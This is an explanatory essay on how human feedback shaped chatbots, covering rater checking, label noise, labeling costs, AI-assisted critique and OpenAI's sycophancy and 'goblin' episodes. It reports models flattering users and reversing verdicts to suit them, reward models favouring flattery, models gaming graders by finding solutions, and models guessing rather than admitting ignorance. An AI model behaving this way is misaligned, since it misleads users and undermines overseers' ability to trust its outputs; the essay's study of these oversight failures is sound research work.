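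Raters can detect one kind of sycophancy only by comparing conversations, not by searching the web. In another test, Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 2 a correct argument that the sun looks white from space. When the user claimed to like the argument, Claude 2 praised it as strong and scientifically accurate. When the user claimed to dislike it, Claude 2 called it flawed and wrongly denied that sunlight is a true mix of visible colors. A rater who saw only the first conversation would find a polite answer with nothing wrong in it, and couldn't tell that the verdict depended on the user's taste.

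Raters may also never see the conditions under which a flaw appears. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a team at Meta, tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. However carefully raters check, they can't penalize this added agreement if they only judge answers produced without such profiles.

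Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The reward model's training data mixed human judgments of helpfulness with AI judgments of harmlessness. It scored the flattering paragraph above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare corrections were single sentences like "That seems wrong to me", so the flattery may have scored higher because it had some content. The model usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above the flattery, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattery higher 45% of the time.

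In a further test, the researchers had the reward model pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the reward model's picks failed to refute the misconception. A judge that always picked a truthful answer when there was one would have failed on about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model didn't pick it.

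The reward model did better across the whole set of misconceptions when the researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for factual accuracy regardless of the user's own beliefs. This suggests that it could partly distinguish truth from flattery but didn't give the difference enough weight by default. When the researchers asked Claude 2 directly, it gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true.

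Sharma and colleagues used 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF to examine whether raters' choices had taught the reward model to favor agreement. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as politeness, truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6%. Raters also favored truthful answers, other things being equal.

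Agreeing with a user is a flaw only when the user's claim is wrong or needs qualifying. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had an AI grader judge both the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched the researchers' majority verdict on 275 of 299 examples. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points; the rest were ties. The gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships. Much of the apparent preference for flattery was therefore a preference for agreeing with people who were right, though raters also favoured agreement on contested moral claims, by 14.7 points.

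Two other datasets gave different results. Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask questions and vote between two models' answers, had an overall gap of 8.6 points, which rose to 23.4 for invalid moral and interpersonal claims. In Community Alignment, which collected judgments from people in five countries to study diverse values, the overall gap was 1.5 points, and raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer for the same kind of invalid claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute some of this to how each project set up the rating. An Arena voter can reward the answer that is nicer to hear, while Community Alignment may have put people in a more reflective frame of mind. The projects also used different people and prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instructions.

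These findings also suggest how a reward model could go wrong even when every label is right. Suppose a user makes a correct claim in 80 of 100 comparisons and a false one in the other 20. Perfect raters would choose the agreeing answer 80 times and the correcting answer 20 times. A reward model that has learned only to prefer agreement would predict 80 of the 100 choices. A developer might well be satisfied with that, because a real reward model with 52 billion parameters predicted only about 72% of the choices in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and recommend rebalancing the data to include enough cases where the user needs correcting. More effort from raters would not help here, because their labels are already correct.

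### Would better instructions have been enough?

In a 2023 online discussion, one commenter argued that developers could easily remove the more obvious kind of sycophancy, seen in a test where users introduce themselves as holding certain views and the model then picks the multiple-choice answer that suits them. The commenter proposed telling raters to avoid sycophancy, showing them a few good and bad examples, and including prompts that tend to elicit it. The commenter thought that typical people could surely recognize this kind of sycophancy, so it would mostly go away after such training. The commenter didn't claim that raters would catch subtler cases.

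By this argument, showing that human feedback is failing requires finding bad behavior that raters miss even with an AI's help, and that persists after they are told to watch for it. Most of the evidence above doesn't meet that standard, because few of the raters had been given such a warning. In later experiments with Meta's Llama 2, fine-tuning on examples of non-sycophantic answers reduced this sort of sycophancy to a very low rate, which fits the prediction. But the experiments used prepared examples, so they didn't test whether raters with better instructions would have produced equally good ones.

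The commenter also doubted that raters had caused the problem, because models that have only learned to predict text are already sycophantic when prompted to act as assistants. Human writing contains plenty of agreement and flattery for a model to imitate. Consistent with this, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Some forms of sycophancy then increased during the training. When the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an older model, two forms decreased.

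Even if a model had a flaw before RLHF, that doesn't explain why RLHF left it in place. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out. It has also become harder to tell where a flaw came from. Since about late 2023, training text has included many conversations with ChatGPT, so even before RLHF, a new model can pick up a habit that an older model got from RLHF.

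The commenter's proposal would fix flaws that are visible to anyone who reads the answer with the right question in mind, and it would take no extra rater time. It wouldn't help much with factual errors. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study already had written instructions to look facts up, and they still flagged about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did. The premise that raters didn't look hard enough is well supported for factual errors, provided that "raters" includes whoever set the fee. It is much weaker for sycophancy, because nobody had clearly asked raters to look for it and some of it was invisible in the conversations they saw.

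## If raters checked so little, can easy checking still explain why RLHF worked?

An activity that people mostly skipped can't explain a success. If a carmaker hardly ever runs crash tests, the low cost of those tests doesn't explain why its cars are safe. Likewise, if raters seldom looked anything up, it seems irrelevant that they could have told good answers from bad ones by checking.

Raters did at least skim the answers, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers almost always noticed when an answer belonged to a different question. Skimming may have been enough for easy checking to explain RLHF's success. Perhaps training works as long as labels are right more often than wrong, or perhaps most of the qualities RLHF needed to train were visible at a glance. A competing explanation is that language models had already learned good behavior before any rater saw their answers.

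### How many raters have to count the eggs?

Suppose one rater in five counts the eggs in the two pancake recipes and picks recipe B, the accurate one, while the other four click at random. Recipe B then gets 60% of the labels, with 20% coming from the careful raters and 40% from the random clickers. If a developer takes the majority vote of five raters from this pool, B wins about 68% of the time. With 101 raters, B wins about 98% of the time.

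Although developers don't ask 101 people about one pair of recipes, a reward model pools labels in a similar way, because it fits one scoring rule to thousands of comparisons. If raters prefer the accurate answer in 60% of similar comparisons, its best-fitting score is about 0.41 higher than the inaccurate answer's, since ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. Better raters would widen this gap, but even a gap of 0.41 pushes the chatbot toward accurate answers.

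Suppose that the four raters who don't count the eggs pick whichever recipe looks better, and that three times out of four they prefer the friendly one with the missing egg. The careful raters then give Recipe B 20% of all the labels, and the others give it another 20%. The remaining 60% go to the wrong recipe, so a majority of 101 raters picks the wrong recipe about 98% of the time, even though just as many people counted the eggs as before. If careless raters lean this way, more than a third of all raters would have to count the eggs before the majority usually chose Recipe B.

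### Experiments with bad labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much random error in preference data a model can tolerate during training. They had a large "gold" reward model compare pairs of summaries and chatbot replies, and corrupted some of its choices. They then trained a smaller language model on the result using direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't require a separate reward model, and counted how often the gold model scored the trained model's outputs above those of the starting model.

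Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but it did harm at 50%, where labels carry no information. Below 30% wrong labels, another ten percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% it could lower it by 20 to 30. It made little difference whether the errors fell at random or mostly on pairs that were close in quality. Gao and colleagues put the error rate in real preference data at 20–40%, so developers have mostly been working in the range where training still helps, though the upper end is close to where the win rate falls fastest.

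Other experiments found that label noise does more harm. In *ROPO* (2024), altering 20% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by up to 14.4%. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40% of the labels cut DPO's accuracy at predicting preferences from about 64% to 55%, not far above chance. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, which is close to the level at which Gao and colleagues' losses become steep. However, it is hard to separate mistakes from differences of taste in such data.

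Reward models seem to learn fairly well even when many of the labels are random. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the labels in a human preference dataset with random ones, then tested reward models trained on the result on a standard benchmark where guessing would score about 50%. The reward model picked the better answer 84% of the time with the original labels, 76% with half the labels random, and 72% with three-quarters random. This resembles the recipe example, where one careful rater in five was enough as long as the others had no shared preference.

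But none of these experiments tests a mistake that most raters share. Gao and colleagues trained their gold model on human preferences, so if people generally prefer a confident falsehood, the gold model probably scores it higher too, and the experiment counts that score as correct. Afsharrad and colleagues found that the noise they call systematic was nearly harmless, but it moved each label just one step up or down the scale, such as from "much better" to "better", and seldom made the worse answer the winner.

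*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) offers a more direct comparison, studying whether a strong model can learn from a weak model's labels. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong one would get 80% right after training on correct labels. If the strong model gets 70% right after training on the weak model's labels instead, it has recovered half the gap.

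An appendix compares sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the strong model was substantially more accurate than its labels. When the mistakes followed a pattern that the strong model could easily reproduce, it was barely more accurate than the labels. In the most extreme test, every question included a sentence stating the weak model's answer, which the strong model could copy. The share of the gap that the strong model recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

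### Do real raters' mistakes lean one way?

The crowdworkers who missed more errors in assertive answers suggest that they do. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case. One person in its data rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Random answers like these would average out, but the paper's evidence on judgments of harm is more worrying.

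It comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these people by how much their ratings varied within a topic, such as self-harm, compared with random groups of their own ratings, and called those with more variation inconsistent. The more consistent half rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. If the inconsistent raters are the mistaken ones, their mistakes make the combined verdict more lenient rather than cancelling out.

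According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The effect appears smaller in the appendix, which describes simulated panels of five raters. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of raters changes 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changes another 11 verdicts. Together, these changes affect 18.7% of verdicts, which may be where the abstract's figure comes from.

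Even 11% would matter if it held for ordinary training data, but there are reasons to expect less. Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests, where a small shift in the average can flip a verdict. The stricter raters also may not have been the more careful ones. The dataset contains mild and serious requests on the same topics, so someone who rates by topic alone will look more consistent than someone who distinguishes a question about the warning signs of self-harm from a request for methods.

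Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, so more diligence might not remove it. They leave open whether filtering out the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

### Did RLHF succeed where a glance was enough?

If skimming was enough for RLHF to work, RLHF should have worked best on what a rater can see by skimming, such as a polite tone, a clear layout, or the refusal of a crude request for bomb-making instructions. It should have worked worst where a rater would have to look something up or follow many steps. For example, a rater can't tell a made-up citation with a plausible author and title from a real one without searching for it.

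The evidence fits this fairly well. InstructGPT became much better at following instructions but still invented facts. It made things up less often on tasks where the prompt contained everything the answer needed, and on those tasks raters could check the answer against the prompt without searching elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues' raters were likewise less reliable on misconceptions that were harder to recognize.

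Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment points the same way. These are their reward models' scores by type of task:

| Task | Original labels | Half the labels random |
|---|---|---|
| Easier chat | 94% | 89% |
| Safety | 90% | 88% |
| Harder chat | 73% | 64% |
| Reasoning | 80% | 62% |

The reward model could still learn from very poor labels to recognize a good chat reply or a proper refusal, but its scores fell much more on harder chat and reasoning. The reasoning scores are erratic, though. They rose again to 72% when three-quarters of the labels were random, and were still 67% when all the labels were random.

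Some flaws don't fit the prediction. InstructGPT gave long, heavily hedged answers to simple questions, which anyone could see, and the flattery of the April 2025 GPT-4o update was also obvious. Raters or users must have noticed these flaws and not minded them, or even liked them in a single answer. So feedback will remove a flaw only if the person judging can see it and dislikes it.

We would also expect this pattern if human feedback had contributed very little. A model can imitate the plentiful polite, well-organized writing on the internet, but the internet doesn't contain every fact a user might ask about. A model that has never learned a fact can't state it correctly, however good its raters are. But a good rater could still teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, so ignorance doesn't fully explain why models made things up.

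### Did pretraining supply the behavior?

After pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, a model can continue a conversation like a patient teacher or like an internet troll. According to the rival explanation, RLHF only had to select the teacher, and its success depended little on whether raters could check the teacher's facts.

The strongest evidence for this comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which used no human labels. The method gives a few comparisons random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time. It searches for a set in which the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other, as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" would. The idea is that labels will fit together this way if they all reflect one concept the model already has, such as helpfulness.

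On a public set of comparisons, a model trained on these labels agreed with the majority of four human raters 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on ordinary human labels. Wen and colleagues then used the method to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used that to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it did as well as an assistant trained with the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. If an assistant can do about as well without human raters, easy rating is probably not essential to making one.

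The experiment doesn't show that developers could have done without raters in 2022, because a recent model may have picked up the results of earlier raters' work from ChatGPT conversations in its pretraining text. Another Anthropic reward model scored the two assistants, and it may share their blind spots. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on math and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's human labels are of higher quality. So human checking apparently did help, most of all on tasks that can't be checked at a glance.

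The method also fails when the model doesn't already have the concept. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only to judge which poem was better. Its labels were no better than chance, because nothing in pretraining connects good poetry with the sun.

Burns and colleagues' main experiments give more limited support to the rival explanation, that strong models can learn well from bad labels. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between that weaker model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. This was on language tasks such as judging sentiment or common sense. GPT-4 had evidently learned much of what these tasks require already, and the poor labels mostly served to indicate which task to do. But strong models usually recovered only about 10% of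 the gap on the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. This task was the closest to RLHF, so strong models' ability to learn from bad labels probably doesn't explain much of RLHF's success.

Researchers disagree about why students outperform their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three proposed advantages of the student: greater capacity, stronger constraints during training, and stopping before it absorbs the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues saw signs of the third. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell as it learned to copy the teacher's mistakes. Most research assumes clean data, as *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out, whereas real teachers often have systematic biases.

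A related argument is that judging is simpler to learn than doing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tries to explain why training through a reward model works better than training directly on people's preference labels, even though a reward model can't contain more information about those preferences than the labels it learned from. In an experiment on summarizing online posts, a small model trained directly on the preferences beat human-written summaries 50% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. The small model won 56% of the time when it learned from new summaries ranked by a reward model trained on the same preferences.

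The paper finds most support for the explanation that judging summaries well takes simpler rules than writing them well, so a model can learn to judge from fewer examples. The reward model then narrows the search to summaries that score well under simple rules. This helps explain how a modest number of labels could have a large effect, but it doesn't make the labels correct. If raters went by tone, the simplest reward model that fits their labels would also score summaries by tone.

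### Can both explanations be true?

A rough calculation suggests that easy checking can still explain why RLHF worked, even if each judgment was unreliable. Suppose pretraining leaves a model with 1,024 possible ways of behaving, and the developer wants one of them. Ten perfectly reliable yes-or-no judgments would identify it if each ruled out half of the remaining candidates. A judgment that is right only 60% of the time provides about 0.029 bits of information, compared with one bit for a perfect judgment, so the developer would need roughly 345 of them, provided that their errors are independent. InstructGPT's developers collected rankings for far more prompts than that, about 33,000.

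The same calculation shows why such labels couldn't have produced RLHF's results on their own. At 60% reliability, 33,000 judgments carry less than 1,000 bits, about as much as a text message of 120 characters. The true total was higher, since raters ranked several answers to each prompt. This is enough information to choose among behaviors a model already has, but far too little to teach it basic knowledge such as what a recipe is.

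So pretraining may have left raters a job of selection small enough to do in a hurry, because the differences that mattered most were easy to see. Their choices still had to favor the better output more often than not. Gao and colleagues' models got worse when the labels were random, which rules out the most extreme version of the rival explanation, that any feedback at all would have worked. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that developers could now make this selection by other means, but in 2022 it may still have depended on raters.

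The easy-verification explanation holds only in a weaker form than Hubinger's claim that people can establish whether a model did anything bad. Hurried labels that are right more often than not about tone and format can produce a pleasant assistant without anyone establishing whether its answers are true.

To find out how much each explanation contributes, researchers could take a model pretrained only on text from before ChatGPT and train copies of it on careful labels, hurried labels, the model's own labels and random labels. If pretraining supplied nearly everything, the first three copies should behave much alike. If checking matters, the copy trained on careful labels should make fewer of the mistakes that hurried readers miss. The sun poems would be a useful second test, because a rater can spot the word "sun" in seconds and the model wouldn't favor the word until raters rewarded it.

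## What does more spending on checking buy?

To compare careful labels with hurried ones, somebody would have to pay for the careful ones. Supporters of the budget view can reply that the bill is small for the companies involved. Suppose a developer wants 100,000 labels. At five minutes each and $30 an hour, the labels cost $250,000. If experts paid $150 an hour spend an hour on each label, the cost is $15 million. At eight hours per label, long enough to look up a report's sources and redo its calculations, the work costs $120 million and occupies about 400 experts for a year.

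The formula d(t) gives a rough estimate of what checkers would catch with the extra money. The table assumes that they could eventually find every flaw. It compares quick flaws, which take five minutes to find on average, with slow ones, which take 500 minutes.

| Check per label | Cost of 100,000 labels | Quick flaws caught | Slow flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes at $30 an hour | $250,000 | 63% | 1% |
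| 15 minutes at $30 an hour | $750,000 | 95% | 3% |
| 1 hour at $150 an hour | $15 million | almost 100% | 11% |
| 8 hours at $150 an hour | $120 million | almost 100% | 62% |

The second row offers the best value. Giving ordinary raters fifteen minutes instead of five costs another $500,000 and cuts the share of quick flaws they miss from 37% to 5%. The hour-long expert checks cost twenty times as much and add little for flaws of this kind. A developer would buy them for the expert's knowledge, which the table doesn't include.

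### What raters earn and what developers spend

These wages are realistic. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide from a company that recruits raters for AI developers, puts average US pay at $31 an hour in early 2026. Experts earn more. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report, cites Mercor's figure of $111 an hour for the average pay of its own contractors. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job advertisements, showed a median of $90 an hour for math and science roles open to US residents on 4 December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the median ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes offers to attorneys at $400 an hour. That rate would raise the cost of the eight-hour labels to $320 million.

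Advertised rates probably overstate what many raters earn. The 160 US data workers surveyed by the labor union CWA reported a median wage of $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

Developers spend far more on human data than any row of the table requires. *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that each leading AI company was spending around $1 billion a year on it. The figure comes from Garrett Lord, the head of Handshake, which sells such data and so has a reason to overstate the market's size, but other figures are in line with it. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on experts and simulated training environments, rising to $8 billion by 2030. Handshake's own annualized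 revenue from AI training has reached nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million (Hornstein and Weinberg, *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*).

100,000 expert labels would cost 1.5% of $1 billion if each took an hour, and 12% if each took eight hours. Recruiters also take a cut. Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays out more than $4 million a day on gross revenue of about $2 billion a year, so contractors get roughly three-quarters of what customers pay. With that cut included, the eight-hour labels would cost about $165 million.

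How expensive this looks depends on what it is compared with. The blogger ddkang estimates in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that high-quality human data costs more than the computing power for post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. But post-training is only part of the total cost. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. Even the eight-hour labels would add less than 1% to that.

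Developers may have left raters so little time because they preferred to spend the money on something else. Perrigo reports that the most lucrative data now comes from people with PhDs, who write down each step of solving a problem so that models can learn to imitate them. This work makes models more capable, but it doesn't involve checking ordinary answers for errors like missing eggs. Low-paid workers apparently still do much of that checking. In July 2025, TIME quoted the researcher Milagros Miceli on a boom in people "checking in on existing AI models", often the same people who used to label data and moderate content. If this is right, it gives the budget view some support, because the money for more careful checking exists and developers have chosen to spend it elsewhere.

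Spending more doesn't guarantee careful checking, though. A contractor who earns a flat fee for an eight-hour check has even more reason to only glance at the output than Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had. Mercor's chief executive says demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply, but a founder who spoke to Barber and Denain thought that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the hard part was managing them and controlling quality. One researcher they interviewed wondered how to make sure contractors weren't just asking a language model. A developer could have a second expert redo a random tenth of the eight-hour labels for another $12 million. That is affordable too, but someone has to organize it and decide who is right when the experts disagree.

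### One label, many answers

A developer pays for a label once, and the model that the label helps train may then answer billions of questions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. Labels costing $120 million would come to 24 cents per user. If every user asked one question a week for a year, the labels would cost less than half a cent per answer. Paying someone $30 an hour to check each answer for five minutes would cost $2.50 per answer, or $65 billion for the year.

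This is why the budget view is much more convincing for training than for monitoring a model in use. A developer can afford to spend heavily on checking 100,000 training labels even if it could never afford to check every answer the model gives. The same multiplication applies to mistakes, because if a rater misses an error and the model learns from that label, it may repeat the error for many people. The extra ten minutes that would have caught the error were therefore worth far more than $5.

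Labels also become less useful as models change. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training, according to its post on the sycophancy episode. If every update needed 100,000 fresh eight-hour labels, the yearly cost would be $600 million, over half of what Lord says a leading company spends on all its human data. Some old labels would remain useful, since a wrong quantity in a recipe is wrong whichever model wrote it. But the raters who made them couldn't have marked down a bad habit that first appeared in a later model.

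### Many hurried labels or a few careful ones?

At any budget, a developer has to choose between many hurried labels and fewer careful ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested this tradeoff in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* by putting a price on both kinds of label and looking for the best mix at each budget. Burns and colleagues had earlier studied what a strong model can learn from weak labels alone.

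Their questions were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, for example on common sense or reading comprehension. A good label came from the test's answer key and cost $1. A weak label came from a small language model with half a billion parameters and cost $0.10. The dollars were imaginary, and no human raters took part. The researchers trained a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, first on the weak labels and then on the good ones. These were the best results at each budget, averaged over three tests on which guessing would score 50%:

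| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes. On a small budget, a developer should buy only weak labels, because 65 good ones are too few to train the model properly, while 650 weak ones mostly push it in the right direction. On a large budget, the developer should buy only good labels, because it can afford enough of them to train the model about as fully as possible. In between, a mixture works best. At $257, nine labels in ten were weak, but they accounted for only about half of the spending. At $1,025, weak labels accounted for about 4% of it.

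On this evidence, hurried labels may have been a sensible purchase for a small project in 2022, but they make less sense for a company that spends $1 billion a year. Returns also fell quickly in the experiment. Each row costs about four times as much as the one before it, while the gain shrinks from ten points to five. Better use of the labels sometimes helped as much as more money. Adding two weakly labeled examples to the prompt raised accuracy at the $65 budget from 70% to 75%.

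Larger models needed fewer labels, as Shlegeris had hoped when he suggested buying fewer, better ones. In a separate test on exam questions from many academic subjects, training on 256 or 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but it brought out most of a 70-billion-parameter model's. GPT-4o mini, a commercial OpenAI model, reached 92% accuracy after training on about ten examples, but OpenAI had already trained it to answer questions, so size may not be the reason.

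If the results carried over to real labels, careful checking would look cheap. If a good label took an expert eight hours at $150 an hour, the 4,097 good labels in the last row would cost $4.9 million. At that rate, $120 million would pay for about two dozen such sets, each for a different judgment the developer wants the model to learn.

These results may not carry over fully, for several reasons. The good labels came from an answer key, so they were right by definition, but an expert who spends eight hours on a report can still be wrong. The weak labels contained a small model's mistakes, which may not be biased the way hurried people's mistakes are when a falsehood sounds confident. The model already knew much of what the tests covered, so the labels mainly had to bring that knowledge out. Mallen and Belrose note that they did not test how to get above 99% accuracy, or how to train a model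 that writes long answers or acts on its own. At the largest budget in the table, the model was still wrong on 13% of questions. Human labels may also matter more for math and code, where Wen and colleagues' assistant did worse without them.

More recently, developers have moved some of their spending from judging outputs to building automatic tests. A developer buys a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a grader that scores every attempt the model makes. Barber and Denain report that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and that developers want the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Over that many attempts, the price works out to about $1.60 to $31 per judgment, so the cheapest tasks cost less per judgment than a five-minute label from a $30-an-hour rater. They also cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing power per task, so a developer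 who saves a few hundred dollars by buying a sloppy grader may waste more than that on computing.

But a grader repeats its mistakes on every attempt. The interviewees worried most about models that score well without doing the task, for instance by looking up the solution in a later version of the program. Making a grader robust to this took many rounds of revision. One researcher pointed out that even a robust grader may check only part of what matters, since many solutions can pass the same tests and some are much better designed than others.

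### Help from other models

Machine help can also get more from the same budget. In an early success, contractors who worked with one of McAleese and colleagues' critics found more of the bugs in a program than contractors who worked alone. Other researchers had two AI systems debate a question in front of a person. Mallen and Belrose cite a 2024 experiment in which a judge deliberately put at a disadvantage made better decisions when the debaters were more persuasive. By the time of Barber and Denain's interviews, the grader for a training task was typically either a program that runs tests or a language model that scores the attempt against written criteria.

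The main objection is that a critic may miss the same flaws as the model it criticizes, especially if both learned from similar data. Suppose raters and a critic each catch 60% of flaws on their own. If their misses are unrelated, only 16% of flaws get past both. If they miss the same flaws, 40% still get through. A developer who wrongly assumes the misses are unrelated will underestimate the number of undetected flaws by more than half, and may release a model that it would have held back if it had relied on raters alone.

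Supporters of machine help can answer that developers should measure the overlap. They can plant flaws, as McAleese and colleagues did with bugs, and count how many both the rater and the critic miss. This works for the kinds of flaw people think to plant, but it is less reassuring about the rest, because people are unlikely to plant a flaw that neither they nor models tend to notice. The problem is worse when contractors secretly use chatbots, because the developer thinks it is paying for a human expert's independent opinion but gets a second opinion from a model.

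### What removed the flattery and the goblins?

If too little checking caused detectable flaws, we would expect developers to have fixed them by checking more. In the cases OpenAI has described in detail, the fix was usually something else.

OpenAI did a good deal of checking before it launched the flattering GPT-4o update. It ran automated tests, asked experienced staff to spend significant time talking to the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Nobody had told the staff to look for sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the staff who tested the model were more worried about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI later said that trusting the favorable results over these testers' unease was "the wrong call".

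The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a reward for users' thumbs-up clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Clicks are cheap labels because users give them for free, and each takes about a second. Collecting ten times as many would have measured more precisely what users liked in the moment, but the model would have been just as flattering.

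OpenAI first changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, then restored the previous version of the model, which removed the changed reward along with the rest of the update. For later launches, the company promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release. Until then, the tests that could block a release had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. A sycophancy test adds some checking, but it is narrow and costs little. OpenAI had already paid for the experts' check, and a bigger budget would not have made the company act on their unease.

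The extreme flattery went away, but sycophancy in general did not, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in 2026. A pre-launch test without user profiles would also miss the extra agreement they cause.

Spending more time on each label can't expose a flaw that is visible only across many answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Any user could see the word, but a rater who saw one "little goblin" in an otherwise good answer had no reason to mark it down, and might have found it charming. Because the flaw was how often the goblins appeared, an expert could study a single answer for eight hours without noticing anything wrong. A simple word count over many answers would reveal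 the problem.

OpenAI traced most of the mentions of goblins to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of those mentions. Codex, the company's coding agent, helped staff compare answers that contained the creatures with answers to the same tasks that didn't. They found that a reward meant to encourage the nerdy style usually scored the answers with creatures higher. The habit then spread to answers outside that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as training examples. Codex's help was useful, and the risk of shared blind spots was smaller than usual because people had already told it which words to look for.

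OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, which changed the incentive. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and as soon as employees tested it in Codex, they noticed that it kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt to curb this. The flaw was obvious and harmless, and people had spotted it in November, but it was still turning up in a new model about five months later because finding its cause took much longer than noticing it.

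### Invented facts and the reward for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer can detect every wrong answer and still train a model to make things up. This weakens the budget view even on invented facts, which look like its best case because Hosking and colleagues found that hurried crowdworkers missed most factual errors.

Their explanation begins with pretraining. Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues show more generally that avoiding false statements is harder than recognizing them. Such a model's error rate when generating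 statements is at least about twice its error rate when judging whether statements are valid.

A developer can still teach the model to say "I don't know" afterwards. According to Kalai and colleagues, developers mostly don't, because the tests they use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a model knows the answers to 700 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it admits ignorance on those, it scores 700. If it guesses, on average it scores 730 and makes 270 false statements, so a developer who picks the version with the higher score picks the one that guesses.

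The checking in this example is perfect and practically free, because the answer key identifies every false statement. But the result depends on the scoring. If each wrong answer lost a point, the guessing model would score 460 and the honest one would still score 700. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main tests that developers already compete on. They think adding more tests for invented facts, which would be extra checking, can't do much while most of the other tests reward guessing.

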